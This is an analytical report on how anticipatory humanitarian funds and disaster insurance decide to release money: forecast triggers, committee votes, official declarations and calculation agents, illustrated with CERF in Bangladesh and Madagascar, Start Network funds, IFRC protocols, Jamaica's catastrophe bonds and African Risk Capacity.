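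| UNFPA | Moves kits from warehouses to distribution points and hospitals | Hands out hygiene and dignity kits |

CERF approved the full projects at the first trigger, but each budget listed readiness costs separately, and agencies could spend only that part until the second trigger. If the second trigger had not come by 31 October, they would have had to return whatever they hadn't spent. The approvers had therefore decided in June how much could be spent without a second trigger, and nobody would have had to cancel anything if it never came.

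The ten-day trigger was likely to cause false starts. *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action Pilot* includes a test of both triggers on records since 1987. The ten-day trigger would have fired five times, and the five-day trigger would have followed in 1988 and 2019 but not in 1995, 2003 or 2004. The paper also gives the chance of the second trigger following as 30 per cent, but these counts make it 40. At 40 per cent, readiness work is worthwhile under the cost-loss rule if its benefit when the second trigger follows is at least two and a half times its cost. Phoning households to check their accounts probably meets that threshold easily, but the case for trucking kits across five districts is less clear.

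A more serious problem in the same records is that the five-day trigger would have fired without the ten-day one in 2013, 2016 and 2017, so three of the five severe floods would have come without the earlier warning. A scheme that required both triggers in order would have released nothing for those three. The pilot avoided this by letting the second trigger alone release the whole budget. Even then, the Red Crescent could not have taken part, because it needed the days between the triggers to choose households, and FAO and UNFPA expected some of their help to arrive after the flooding had started. Eight events in more than 30 years are too few for exact percentages, but they are enough to rule out a plan that relies on ten days' warning.

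They also complicate reviewing a release during the readiness phase, since that phase may never happen. A scheme that relies on such a review needs a rule for those cases. Unless the rule is to release the money without review, the reviewer will use up time from the five days the agencies have left.

The five-day forecast did fairly well in a test at Sariakandi, a nearby station. It predicted 67 per cent of floods above the danger level, and 29 per cent of its alarms were false. So p in the cost-loss rule is about 0.71, slightly above the point where review stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. However, the test used the plain danger level, and forecasts of higher water may be less reliable.

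Other CERF frameworks have a second trigger that can release the money if the first does not. In Afghanistan, the money goes out if either the February forecast for spring rain or the April drought index is bad enough. The April index triggered the release of US$6.7 million in 2025. Haiti's framework pays on forecast wind and rain, or on measured wind and rain in case the forecasts miss a storm.

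An approver who agrees to a second trigger should ask how often the two together will release money. CERF says the Afghan forecast threshold is met one year in 4.2 and the index threshold one year in 5.2. If those figures describe each trigger as a whole and the two are independent, at least one will fire about once in 2.6 years, which is more often than CERF intends its frameworks to release money. If the index meets its threshold only in years when the forecast does too, the figure stays at 4.2. The actual frequency is probably somewhere in between, and a designer can estimate it by running both triggers on data from past years.

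### What Bangladesh changed by 2025

The scheme has activated once more, in July 2024, when CERF allocated US$6.2 million within minutes of the alert. OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) describes the current version, which covers a wider area than the pilot and uses improved forecasting models. CERF has committed US$6 million to this version, and other funders have added US$4 million.

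The five-day trigger at Bahadurabad is the same as in 2020, but the readiness trigger is stricter. *From Inception to Impact* (2025), a slide deck from November, puts it at a flow expected once in ten years, compared with once in five years in the pilot. This should mean fewer false starts. More floods will probably also reach the five-day trigger without a readiness phase, unless the newer models are good enough to make up for the higher threshold. In late 2024, CERF also described a second station, downstream at Mawa, where a forecast of 0.5 metres above the danger level activates the framework.

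A readiness phase matters less if agencies do its work before the season. In 2020, WFP planned to check its lists by phone after the ten-day trigger. According to the slides, it has since registered 500,000 households in advance. Advance registration does more to protect recipients from a short warning than any change to the threshold could, and it lets the person approving the plan check whether the list is complete by June.

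Approval has become harder to coordinate as schemes have multiplied. *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability*, a study of the CERF pilot, found that the pilot ran separately from the planning of the government and other humanitarian organisations. *Anticipatory Action Mechanisms in Bangladesh* (Anticipatory Action Technical Working Group, 2026) counted 24 active frameworks for eight hazards as of 19 May 2026, with US$37.5 million allocated in advance, but United Nations in Bangladesh (2026) reported 26 frameworks and more than US$20 million before that year's cyclone season.

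Small differences between these plans can matter. The Red Crescent's flood protocol, as published by IFRC, uses the same gauge and the same 0.85 metres as the CERF pilot, but it also requires the forecast to stay above that level for three days. During a short flood, the CERF pilot could therefore pay while the Red Crescent didn't, and neighbours on different lists would see only that some of them had received money. Officials who approve one plan should have the others to compare it with.

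### Red Cross early action protocols

An early action protocol is the Red Cross counterpart of a CERF framework. A National Society, such as the Bangladesh Red Crescent, writes down the trigger, the actions and the budget. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) approves the protocol and pays for it from its Disaster Response Emergency Fund. Full protocols last five years. In 2022 the IFRC added a simplified version for societies that found the full one too demanding. It lasts up to two years and provides at most about 220,000 Swiss francs.

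IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) covers the first three years of the simplified version. The fund conducted the review with the American Red Cross, using protocol documents and 36 interviews with people from National Societies, IFRC offices and the Red Cross's Climate Centre. They interviewed no recipients, and the fund was reviewing its own product, so the review's finding that societies are generally satisfied deserves less weight than its dates and counts.

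National Societies had submitted 46 simplified protocols by June 2025, and the IFRC had approved 21. The simplified protocols were quicker to write, but approval took an average of 205 days from submission, compared with 191 days for full protocols. Drafts were back with the National Society for revision for most of the 205 days, so adding reviewers in Geneva would shorten only part of the delay. The IFRC has since given societies at most three months for revisions.

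Given these times, a society that wants cover from 1 June would have to submit its protocol by about 8 November the previous year. Most simplified protocols also take six to twelve months to write, so a society needs 13 to 19 months to get at most 24 months of cover. The review recommends extending the limit to five years, and these figures support that.

Five simplified protocols had activated by June 2025. The hazard arrived in Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Greece, but not in Djibouti or Nepal. In two of the three countries where it arrived, the protocol activated closer to the event than planned, and the societies missed opportunities to help people beforehand. Five activations are far too few to estimate how reliable the triggers are, since three hits in five could come from triggers that are right a third of the time or nine times in ten. The late activations are more informative, because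 the approvers could have tested whether the triggers left enough time to act. A trigger may look good on historical data and still leave too little time in practice, and IFRC found that some of the lead times were unrealistic.

Approving a plan in advance also doesn't put money in the society's account. In Djibouti, the forecast crossed the threshold on 14 November 2023 and the society gave official notice the next day, but the IFRC's money arrived seven days after that. The society was able to start work on 16 November only because it had its own funds. In Greece, the society activated its heatwave protocol on 8 June 2024 and the IFRC approved it later that day. So someone still gave approval after the warning, although in 2018 Wilkinson and colleagues had found no room for further judgement. As with Cuba's procedure, it is unclear what that person was entitled to refuse.

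The review recommends that the IFRC clarify whether a society may activate its protocol when a disaster is plainly coming but the forecast hasn't crossed the threshold, who has the authority to decide, and what information they need. Unlike a power to refuse activation, a power to activate below the threshold could reduce missed events, but it could also weaken the trigger. Societies already find it hard to tell what counts as a good enough trigger, and if activating without one becomes easy, they have less reason to work out a sound threshold. Stating in the protocol who decides and what evidence they must record would limit this risk.

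### Changed circumstances and ageing plans

The person who approves a plan in June can't know what the district will be like in August. OCHA writes of CERF's ordinary grants that "context matters", and its staff weigh the facts of each crisis before recommending one. Advance approval loses that case-by-case judgment, but approvers can still foresee some kinds of problem and write alternatives into the plan, which keeps the release automatic. The Bangladesh pilot began during the Covid-19 pandemic, and its agreement covered what to do if Red Crescent volunteers couldn't travel or the post office couldn't pay. The Red Crescent society would then choose households from its 2017 and 2019 flood lists and, as far as possible, use another payment company. For problems nobody foresaw, a scheme needs either a veto or agencies with the freedom to change how they deliver.

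Some triggers also depend on people who may not cooperate when the money is needed. Colombia's Red Cross has a simplified protocol for people displaced by armed conflict, approved in March 2025, whose triggers include official documents such as the minutes of a local committee. Armed groups sometimes cause officials to delay or suppress those documents. Formally, nobody has to approve the release, but anyone who can withhold the minutes can stop it. An approver should check who produces the data as carefully as they check the threshold.

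Plans also go out of date as rivers shift, households move and forecasters change their models, so it makes sense to put a time limit on the approval. But cover can lapse if the new plan isn't ready when the approval expires. The Bangladesh Red Crescent was revising its flood protocol to add a second river basin, the Padma, and could not finish before the 2026 monsoon. According to the request IFRC published, it asked to extend the old protocol to 31 October 2026 because the modelling and the review by the national forecasting agencies needed more time. An extension keeps people covered, but under a plan the society considers out of date.

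An activation can also end the cover. According to CERF's table, only nine of its 25 frameworks were active and still had CERF money in mid-November 2025. Nigeria's framework had paid out in September and was under revision with no money left. Cuba's and Haiti's were still listed as active, but activations for Hurricane Melissa had used up their funds in October. Funding for a second storm that season would have needed a new decision, made under the pressure that advance approval is meant to avoid. A fund could reduce this risk by approving a smaller second payout at the outset, if it can afford the larger commitment.

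Pakistan's 2025 floods are the clearest case of an approval that came too late. The Pakistan Red Crescent had a simplified flood protocol for the Kabul River that was due to expire in July, in the middle of the monsoon. The IFRC extended it to the end of October, but the floods in that region struck outside the areas it covered. The society had also submitted a full protocol covering more rivers, which passed technical review in August but still needed the signature of the manager responsible for the fund. The forecast met the new protocol's trigger on the Chenab on 29 August and on the Indus two days later, but the IFRC could not pay without that signature. The German Red Cross and the German foreign ministry paid for the work instead, and final approval came at the end of September. A fund could avoid this by provisionally approving a protocol for the rest of the season once it passes technical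 review.

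## Deciding when the warning comes: threshold check, committee vote or official decision

Even when a fund has approved its plan in advance, someone may still be needed when the warning comes, either just to check that the forecast crossed the threshold or to decide whether to help at all. The Start Network uses a threshold check in Start Ready and a committee vote in the older Start Fund.

### Start Ready's threshold check

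Most decisions in Start Ready come before the hazard season. According to Start Network's *Manuel Start Ready* (2024), the fund's handbook in French, members in a country usually spend 6 to 18 months building a risk model and a costed plan, and then apply for a year's cover. A nine-member committee divides the money between countries and hazards, and cover starts on 1 May. Before each hazard season, members choose the agencies that will do the work. The Start Network signs award letters with these agencies in advance, and each letter takes effect only if the trigger is met.

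When a forecast crosses the threshold, the national team monitoring the model fills in a form and emails it to the network. Network staff check the form against the model's results. If the threshold was crossed, they must reply within 24 hours of receiving the form, even on weekends and public holidays. Their reply activates the plan and confirms the funding. Agencies must start work as soon as they receive it, and the network processes the payment within three working days.

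The weekend rule covers the emailed reply but not the payment. If a team sends its form at six on a Friday evening, staff must reply by six on Saturday, but the network may not process the payment until Wednesday. A cyclone that gives two or three days' warning would arrive before the payment. The quick reply therefore mainly helps agencies that can spend their own money while they wait, as the Red Cross society in Djibouti did. Start Ready partly makes up for the delay with its national reserves, which pay for training, stocks and lists of recipients before the season, whether or not a disaster follows.

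This is a trigger confirmation, since the procedure doesn't allow staff to refuse a release because they expect a mild flood or would rather spend the money elsewhere. It is still useful for someone outside the country to check the reading, because the monitoring team can include representatives of the organisations that will receive the money.

The procedure requires someone in the country to send the form and someone at the network to answer it. The handbook sets a deadline for the answer, but the confirmation step has no rule for what happens if staff miss it. Since agencies start work when they get the email, a missed deadline would presumably leave them waiting. The network could send the model's results directly to its own staff and treat a form as confirmed after 24 hours unless they find a factual error.

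The simple check has one exception: if a country's system falls short of Start Ready's minimum standards, the committee must approve the release after the threshold is crossed and before any money goes out. It aims to decide within 24 hours but doesn't promise to. Reviewing only the weaker systems is sensible, because their triggers are more likely to be wrong. But the handbook also requires every system to meet the standards before it applies for cover, so the exception should arise only if a system has since stopped meeting them or the fund admitted it anyway. In either case, the committee could make its decision before the season, when a day's delay would do no harm.

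### The Start Fund's committees

The Start Fund has no thresholds. Any member can raise an alert about a small or medium-sized crisis, including one that hasn't happened yet, by sending staff a short note. According to Start Network's *Start Fund Handbook* (2023), staff then send every member the alert and a survey on whether the fund should pay, how much, and whether that member could respond. They may also ask an outside organisation for a briefing. For a forecast crisis, they ask for an analysis from FOREWARN, a group of members and forecasting specialists.

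A group drawn from the Start Fund Committee then decides whether to release money and how much. All members must take part in the committee, and their representatives serve on a rota for eight weeks at a time. They read the alert note, the survey results and any briefings, and try to reach a consensus or at least a majority. The fund has guidance on what to ask but deliberately avoids a strict checklist. Staff can decide instead of the rota when the survey result is clear or the request is small. The guideline maximum is £1 million per crisis.

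If the answer is yes, members have 24 hours to submit proposals. A second committee of four to seven people then chooses between the proposals. They come from the affected country if possible, otherwise from the region, and nobody whose organisation has applied can take part. They usually get the proposals 90 minutes to two hours before they meet. One of them chairs and another takes minutes, which the network later shares with all its members along with a recording. The committee can also decide to fund nothing if it thinks others have already met the need.

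The whole process normally takes 72 hours, but the decision to release money takes only the first 24. Members spend the other 48 writing proposals and choosing between them, which Start Ready's members do before the season. Both funds allow a day for the release decision, so most of the difference in speed comes from preparing and choosing proposals. A committee-run fund could save up to two days by approving proposals in advance for its most common crises, while still voting on every release.

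For forecast crises, members can ask for a faster decision ahead of a cyclone, or for up to seven days when a crisis is developing slowly. Finding enough people to decide may be a bigger problem than the timetable. Members can raise alerts on any day, but under the handbook they should do so by Wednesday morning, UK time, if they can. The later stages may otherwise fall on a weekend, when it can be hard to get enough people for project selection. Missed meetings can delay the selection, according to the handbook, and the network's board can penalise members who don't take part, even by ending their membership. Such penalties may improve attendance over a year, but they don't provide a replacement when someone misses a weekend meeting.

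Alert 802, which Thompson and Gibbins cite as an example of the fund's flexibility, concerned an expected rise in displacement across Costa Rica's border. A fixed trigger like Start Ready's would have been impractical because migration doesn't recur as regularly as river floods. The fund's rules required a credible forecast and at least one member able to respond. The fund also couldn't pay if decision-makers concluded that the government or other local organisations could cope without help. The fund uses a committee because reasonable people could disagree about any of these questions.

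The committee's freedom is limited because members aren't supposed to raise anticipation alerts based on a seasonal forecast. This makes the fund poorly suited to droughts forecast several months ahead.

### Adaptability, consistency and the reinsurer

Thompson and Gibbins describe the choice between these funds as a trade-off between adaptability and consistency. A committee can respond to a crisis that nobody modelled, but it may use similar information differently from one case to the next, react more slowly, and be swayed by individual and group biases. The people on the Start Fund's rota change every eight weeks, so similar alerts in March and June may go to different people. Members can see from the shared minutes how a committee reached its decision, but the next committee may still decide differently.

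An organisation can get some of both by running the two kinds of fund side by side. Start Network gives the example of a flood model that covers only the south-west of a country. If forecasters expect a flood in the north-west, members can alert the Start Fund instead. The Pakistan Red Crescent had this problem in 2025, when floods struck outside the areas its protocol covered. Start Ready also sets aside some money for disasters its models miss.

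Consistency matters most when a fund wants to buy reinsurance. Like CERF, Start Ready promises more money than it holds, and a reinsurer can set a price for topping up the pool only if it knows how often the money will run out.

Suppose a pool holds £2 million and promises £1 million to each of five countries if its forecast crosses a threshold. Each country's forecast does so about one year in four, independently of the others. The pool falls short when three or more countries qualify in the same year, which happens about 10 per cent of the time. A reinsurer covering the whole shortfall would pay about £120,000 in an average year. Suppose a committee can also release money below the threshold, which raises each country's annual chance of a payout to 35 per cent. The pool then falls short in about 24 per cent of years, and the reinsurer's average annual payment rises to about £294,000. In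 this invented example, a modest amount of discretion more than doubles the cost of the cover.

A reinsurer can't tell in advance whether a committee will release money in 25 or 35 per cent of years. The committee also finds it easier to approve releases once the pool has spent its own money for the year, because the reinsurer then pays for them. A committee that could only refuse releases would worry a reinsurer less, because it couldn't add payouts, but it might still refuse more often while the pool's own money was at stake.

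Fixed triggers are less predictable than the contract may imply. Start Ready suggests testing each model on at least 20 years of past events. If a trigger would have fired five times in 20 years, its true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 49 per cent. That range is wider than the gap between the two cases above, although simulated years can narrow it if the model is good. Still, a reinsurer can test a fixed rule on other data to decide how far to trust it, whereas it can't test the decisions of next year's committee in this way.

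### The relief chief's El Niño money

On 4 September 2026, Tom Fletcher released US$6 million from CERF for the Grand Sud, a drought-prone region in southern Madagascar. OCHA's announcement, *Madagascar*, cites forecasts of well below-average rain from November to February but doesn't mention a framework or a threshold. It's unclear from the wording whether a trigger released the money, because Fletcher has used similar language when one did.

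OCHA's June briefing, *El Niño 2026–2027* (2026), lists by name 11 frameworks for shocks related to El Niño, and none is in Madagascar. It also says that CERF was preparing "proactive allocations" for high-risk countries without frameworks. The money for the Grand Sud was therefore very probably a discretionary allocation. OCHA may have completed a drought framework for Madagascar over the summer, but the announcement would then probably have mentioned it.

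Madagascar had already received money through a trigger seven months earlier. Its cyclone threshold is a forecast that an intense tropical cyclone will pass within 100 kilometres of the coast with winds above 166 kilometres per hour (Le Borgne, 2026, *Madagascar*). The forecast for Cyclone Gezani met this threshold on 9 February, which released funds immediately. CERF's share was US$3 million (Anticipation Hub, *Governments, UN agencies and NGO partners act ahead of Tropical Cyclone Gezani*).

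Discretion doesn't seem to have harmed the timing much in the Grand Sud. In a statement published in allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026) on 13 July, Fletcher said CERF was ready to pay out up to US$100 million to get ahead of El Niño. The allocation for Madagascar came 53 days later, but still about eight weeks before the forecast dry period. A cyclone scheme could not work with a delay that long. For a drought it may be acceptable, although some work, such as getting seed to farmers before planting, has a deadline earlier than the start of the drought.

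It is harder to judge whether US$6 million was the right amount. allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026) reported in August that El Niño could affect about 425,000 people in 17 southern districts. In October, allAfrica reported that early measures in the south targeted 75,000 people. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as other funding or a focus on the worst-affected districts. With a framework, people would have argued about the amount and coverage before the forecast came, and outsiders could compare the release with a written plan.

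Discretion, unlike advance approval, lets CERF compare countries when many need money in the same year. If CERF keeps some money for discretionary allocations, it can honour its frameworks and still fund places without one. It could also publish a short explanation of each allocation, including the forecast used and how it chose the amount, which would take little time.

It is hard to tell from the public record how much El Niño money was released by threshold check, how much by committee vote and how much by official decision. By early June, frameworks had released US$17.4 million in five countries. Chad accounted for US$4.4 million of that, released in two activations on 30 April and 9 May after national authorities had confirmed the seasonal forecasts, according to Anticipation Hub's *From preparedness to activation* (2026). The UN had released US$50 million by 21 October, according to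 Arete News' *U.N. releases $50M as extreme El Niño threatens 50M with hunger* (2026). Comparing how quickly triggers and officials release money would require a breakdown of that total by method.

Officials also have to decide how to respond to forecasts while a framework is unfinished. The 11 frameworks in OCHA's June briefing total about US$59 million, a third of which was for three frameworks still in development. The largest of these was a US$10 million drought framework for Ethiopia. If a disaster is forecast before such a framework is ready, CERF can wait or make a separate decision.

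Conditional approval, which the relief chief gave for Cyclone Chido while Mozambique's framework was still a draft, may be a better way to handle these cases. For a drought, an official could approve an amount in July, to be released if the September forecast is below an agreed level. The official would still choose the country and the sum, but nobody would need to find time for another decision in September.

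### Declaring a disaster before it happens

Strict audit rules gave local officials in the Philippines, even well-informed ones, a reason to wait until a storm had hit. If they paid for early help and the storm turned away, they risked having to justify the spending to auditors.

Republic Act 12287, passed in 2025, created a "State of Imminent Disaster". Once an official declares that a disaster is about to happen, the authorities can spend money on early measures. The act also provides criteria for making and lifting the declaration. Katch describes it as the world's first national law on anticipatory action. The act grew partly out of a US$7.5 million CERF commitment in 2021, which helped build a coalition of government bodies and aid organisations that later testified before Congress.

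The declaration is a form of release approval. It removes a legal obstacle, but the money still depends on an official's willingness to say publicly that a disaster is coming. The main worry about a false alarm may therefore shift from criticism by auditors to damage to the official's reputation. Politics could matter too, as it seems to in some American disaster declarations. The workload can also be heavy. The Philippines once had six cyclones in five weeks, and at that rate officials may have to consider a new declaration about every six days.

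A government that copies this approach should name in the law the forecast that officials must use. If officials can choose between several, they can usually find one that justifies what they already want to do. A named forecast also gives an official a defence if the storm misses. The law could also bring the declaration into force automatically when the national weather agency's warning reaches a set level, so that early spending doesn't depend on an official's willingness to risk a false alarm. Officials could still cancel the declaration within a few hours.

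Burkina Faso has shown that a government can lead a scheme without a separate declaration for each flood. On 8 September 2025, forecasts reached the thresholds in its national flood plan and activated it, and a UN-managed regional fund immediately released money to two national NGOs. The amount committed was only US$1 million and came from outside the national budget, so this was an easier case than spending public money under Philippine audit rules.

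The Philippines also has a CERF framework for storms, with US$6 million from the fund and US$4 million from partners. A storm forecast could therefore meet the threshold for releasing international money while a local government is still considering a declaration. Aligning the threshold and the declaration would help, for example by making the forecast that triggers the CERF framework sufficient grounds for a declaration.

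The table compares these methods. In all of them, if the person responsible doesn't act, the help waits.

| Method | Who decides | On what information | By when | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start Ready: threshold check | Start Network staff | The country team's form and the model's results | Within 24 hours, including weekends | Agencies wait for the email |
| Start Ready: system below minimum standards | The Start Ready committee | The crossed threshold and the state of the system | Within 24 hours if possible | The money waits |
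| Start Fund: whether to pay | Members on the rota, or staff if the case is clear or small | Alert note, member survey and any outside briefings | Normally within 24 hours, adjustable for forecast crises | The money waits |
| Start Fund: which projects | Four to seven people whose organisations haven't applied | Members' proposals | Normally within 48 hours of the decision to pay | Selection waits |
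| Discretionary CERF allocation | The Emergency Relief Coordinator | Forecasts and expected needs, without a fixed threshold | At the coordinator's discretion; about eight weeks before the forecast dry period in Madagascar | The money waits |
| Philippine declaration | The official with power to declare | The criteria in the law | Before the disaster strikes | Early spending under the law waits |

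## Who confirms a payout in disaster insurance and catastrophe bonds

The UN relief chief and the Start Fund's committees decide how to use money that donors have already given, but in an insurance contract one side loses whatever the other gains from a payout. If a government could approve its own claims, it would be tempted to do so after every bad storm, and investors would either charge more to cover that risk or decline to invest. Investors who could refuse claims would also be tempted to do so, and the government couldn't count on the cover it had bought.

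In parametric insurance, neither the insurer nor the insured country decides whether to pay. They agree on an index and a payout formula before the season, and after a disaster an independent firm, the calculation agent, uses the formula to calculate the payout. This is a trigger confirmation, so the agent does not judge whether the country needs the money.

### How a catastrophe bond pays out

Jamaica has insured itself against hurricanes through catastrophe bonds that the World Bank issued in 2021, 2024 and 2026. Investors buy the bonds and earn interest, but they lose some or all of their principal if a severe enough storm strikes. Under a separate contract, the Bank owes Jamaica the amount that investors lose, so the Bank neither gains nor loses from a payout.

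According to the World Bank's case study of the 2021 bond, Jamaica sends an event notice after a storm to the agent, which calculates the payout from the storm's central pressure and track. The readings come from the US National Hurricane Center, which has no stake in the bond. The Bank pays once the agent's report is available, and nobody assesses the actual losses.

The prospectus for that bond, IBRD's *Floating Rate Catastrophe-Linked Capital at Risk Notes due December 29, 2023* (2021), makes the agent's findings final unless there is a "manifest error". IBRD, the World Bank's main lending arm, must receive written notice of the error within three business days of the report going online. The finding stands if nobody writes in, so this works like a veto limited to obvious mistakes. Nobody can reopen the finding by arguing that another method would have been fairer, and the agent doesn't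 have to check whether the official readings are accurate.

The World Bank divided responsibility in the same way in a 2023 earthquake bond. IBRD's *Issuance of US$350,000,000 Floating Rate Catastrophe-Linked Capital at Risk Notes* requires the bank to pay the insured whatever the investors lose, but the bank takes no responsibility for the agent's report. Jamaica's 2024 bond probably had similar terms.

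The agent is not fully independent. AIR Worldwide, the agent for Jamaica's first two bonds, also estimated the risk for investors. The 2021 prospectus discloses that AIR provided services to both IBRD and the Jamaican government, and that IBRD would indemnify it against some claims. Both sides are protected mainly by the agent's lack of discretion, since anyone with the formula can check its result using the official pressure and track. A scheme that can't find a firm without ties to either side can get much of the same protection by using public data and publishing its formula.

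### Jamaica's bond after Hurricane Melissa

The 2024 bond insured Jamaica for US$150 million when Hurricane Melissa struck on 28 October 2025. The contract divided the island and the surrounding sea into boxes, and the payout depended on which box a storm entered and on its central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. According to *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024*, a record of the bond by the trade publication Artemis, Melissa came ashore at 892 millibars, and the agent found that its pressure and path qualified for the full amount.

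Measurements of the storm triggered this payout, not a forecast. If Melissa had been forecast to hit but had turned away, the bond would have paid nothing. The money also came too late to help anyone prepare.

Most of the dates below come from the World Bank. Its *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) dates the agent's confirmation to nine days after landfall, and the World Bank (2025) announced the confirmation a day later. *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane* (World Bank, 2025) gives the payment date. Artemis estimated the date of the event notice.

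| Step | Who acts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Landfall | | 28 October 2025 |
| Event notice | Government of Jamaica | 29 or 30 October |
| Calculation and report, using official storm data | AIR Worldwide | 6 November |
| Public announcement | World Bank | 7 November |
| Payment | World Bank | 1 December |

Jamaica waited 34 days for the money, 25 of them after the agent's finding. An objection period like the one in the 2021 bond would account for only three business days of those 25. An instant calculation would have saved at most eight days, so a government that wants faster payment should look at how the Bank redeems the notes and transfers the money.

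A Jamaican minister said on 31 October that the bond had triggered (Bloomberg Law, *Jamaica Catastrophe Bond Has Now Triggered, Government Says*, 2025). The minister was right, but under the contract the payout still depended on the agent's report.

Jamaica also had policies with CCRIF, a Caribbean insurance pool that aims to pay within 14 days of a disaster. CCRIF announced a US$70.8 million payout for the cyclone on 31 October, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2025). By 9 November it had paid US$8 million and promised the rest by 13 November, 16 days after landfall. The bond's payout was more useful for rebuilding than for the first weeks of relief, and it was small compared with the damage, which early estimates put at US$6 billion to US$7 billion.

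The same bond had paid nothing for Hurricane Beryl in July 2024. Insurance Journal's *Jamaica Catastrophe Bond Headed for Full Payout After Hurricane, World Bank Says* (2025) reports that the air pressure narrowly missed the level required, although the prime minister had declared the island a disaster area. A declaration like that releases public money in the Philippines, but it had no effect on the bond because the prime minister led the government that would have received the payout.

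The bond's minimum payout is 30 per cent of the cover, which was US$45 million in 2024, and a buyer receives none of it if a storm just misses the threshold. Without giving anyone discretion over the payout, a buyer could ask for a scale that starts at a lower percentage, so that less money depends on a small difference in pressure.

### What the 2026 bond changed

The full payout after Melissa used up the 2024 bond, which had two hurricane seasons left to cover. *FPP 2026 As Passed* (2026), from Jamaica's Ministry of Finance, records a refund of US$6.7 million on top of the US$150 million, presumably for premium covering the unused period. Jamaica then had no catastrophe bond until May 2026, shortly before the next season.

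| | 2024 bond | 2026 bond |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | US$150 million | US$200 million |
| Index | Central pressure and path | Central pressure and path |
| Calculation agent | AIR Worldwide | Moody's RMS |
| Payout, if any | 30 to 100 per cent of the cover | 30 to 100 per cent of the cover |
| Estimated chance of a payout each year | 2.34 per cent | 3.86 per cent |
| Expected loss to investors each year | 1.5 per cent | 2.48 per cent |
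| Investors' margin for taking the risk | 7 per cent a year | 6.75 per cent a year |

The new bond also runs for four seasons, and its trigger uses a grid of 19 boxes. Moody's RMS replaced AIR as both risk modeller and calculation agent, but the agent's job is the same. Artemis noted the change of agent before the sale.

On these estimates, the chance of at least one payout in four years rises from about 9 per cent to about 15 per cent. Jamaica may have bought thresholds that are easier to meet, which would make sense after Beryl. But some of the rise could come from a different model of the same storms. AIR had put the annual chance at 2.37 per cent for the 2021 bond and 2.34 per cent for the 2024 one, and the jump came when Moody's RMS took over the modelling. Running both sets of thresholds through one model would show whether the new ones are easier to meet, and a government should ask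 for that comparison before deciding whether the new cover is better.

### The pandemic facility's two windows

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility had an insurance window with a strict trigger and a cash window that people controlled. The insurance window could pay up to US$425 million, backed by US$320 million of bonds and US$105 million of similar contracts, called swaps, that the facility sold to investors in 2017. Donations funded the cash window of up to about US$64 million, and a steering body of donor countries governed it.

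The insurance window paid only if an outbreak met conditions on the number of affected countries, cases and deaths, and on how fast the outbreak was growing. It couldn't pay until at least 12 weeks after the outbreak's official start. Even the riskier class of bonds required at least 20 deaths in a second country, which is rare even in severe Ebola outbreaks.

The Ebola epidemic that began in the Kivu region of the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people but did not meet these conditions, so the insurance window paid nothing. By the thirteenth month, the cash window had paid US$31 million, while the facility had paid investors US$75.5 million in premiums. Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the World Bank, called the facility "an embarrassing mistake".

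COVID-19 met the insurance conditions on 17 April 2020, nearly four months after doctors first identified the outbreak. The 12-week wait accounts for most of that time. Investors then owed US$195.83 million, the maximum for a coronavirus. Holders of the riskier bonds lost all their principal, and holders of the safer ones lost a sixth. The trigger worked as written, but the virus had already spread around the world, so the money came too late for early containment.

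For Ebola, human decisions worked better than the trigger because the steering body could pay for an outbreak that stayed mostly in one country. The cash window still wasn't fast, as it paid US$31 million in 13 months, a modest sum for an epidemic of that size. This result also doesn't support adding a release approval to the insurance, because an approval step couldn't have started a payout for Ebola and would have further delayed the one for COVID-19.

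Human judgement would have been more useful in 2017, when the conditions were approved in advance. Whoever agreed to the 20-death condition could have tested it on earlier Ebola outbreaks, as CERF did with flood records in Bangladesh, and seen how rarely it would pay out. The donors could also have put more of their money into the cash window, which needed no premium.

### African Risk Capacity's spending plan

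In the World Bank's description of its bond for Jamaica, nobody approves how the government will use a payout. African Risk Capacity (ARC) keeps the money until it approves the government's second, more detailed plan.

*Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity* (Poole, Anand and colleagues, 2024) describes how a payout proceeds in Malawi. The government writes a final implementation plan and gets it approved, ARC confirms the payout, and the money goes to the Reserve Bank of Malawi. The finance ministry then commits the money to the disaster department on the basis of the plan. The agriculture ministry buys seed and other supplies, and the disaster department sends money to district councils for cash transfers. Village committees choose households, and the councils verify them.

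Money passes through many offices between the central bank and a farmer, so it makes sense to approve a spending plan first. An approved plan makes it harder for a government to spend drought money on something else, and it shows who must do what when the money arrives. A bond's calculation agent can't provide this protection, because a correct reading doesn't show whether the government is ready to spend.

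Reviewing a payout takes time when farmers have little of it. In interviews by Poole and colleagues, one person described January to April as short and critically important. Another explained that a payout after crops fail in December or January could pay for replanting between March and May. If the evidence of failure is clear by mid-January and farmers need seed by early March, there are about six weeks for the plan, the transfer, the purchases and the deliveries. A two-week review would take up a third of that time.

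Malawi's late payout in 2024/25 doesn't show how long ARC's approval takes, because slow satellite data also contributed to the delay. ARC keeps the money while it checks the plan, and the farmers suffer if approval is slow.

Much of the plan doesn't depend on where the drought strikes, so ARC and the government could agree on suppliers, delivery partners and how to choose households before the season, and leave only the districts and amounts for later. Poole and colleagues suggest requiring countries to prepare and maintain lists of recipients in advance. ARC could also give itself five days to object to the remaining details, after which the plan would count as approved. ARC could still stop a bad plan, but seed deliveries would no longer be delayed because it hadn't replied.

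### Insurance that pays before the losses

Poole and colleagues studied ARC's anticipatory drought insurance for Malawi and Zambia. It offers up to US$6 million of cover and complements ARC's ordinary drought policies, which pay after losses occur. OCHA helped develop the product and funded the study.

ARC's model did not use a seasonal forecast when the study came out in August 2024, although ARC presents the product as forecast-based and was considering adding one. The software, Africa RiskView, combines past rainfall with current satellite observations to estimate whether crops are getting enough water, and from that how many people a drought will affect and what help will cost. The policy pays after the rain has failed but before hunger sets in. The cyclone policy for Fijian cooperatives is closer to true forecast insurance because it pays part of the money before landfall, based on predicted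 winds.

ARC, the insurer, confirms the payout and also approves the spending plan. Malawi's sequence has no separate calculation agent, so ARC makes the determination that an outside firm makes for Jamaica's bond. The study also assumes that ARC and the government agree on the forecast. If that means both must accept the result before ARC pays, the two parties with the most at stake would help decide whether the payout is made. Malawi had already disputed a result from ARC's model in 2016, so a contract should specify what happens if the two disagree.

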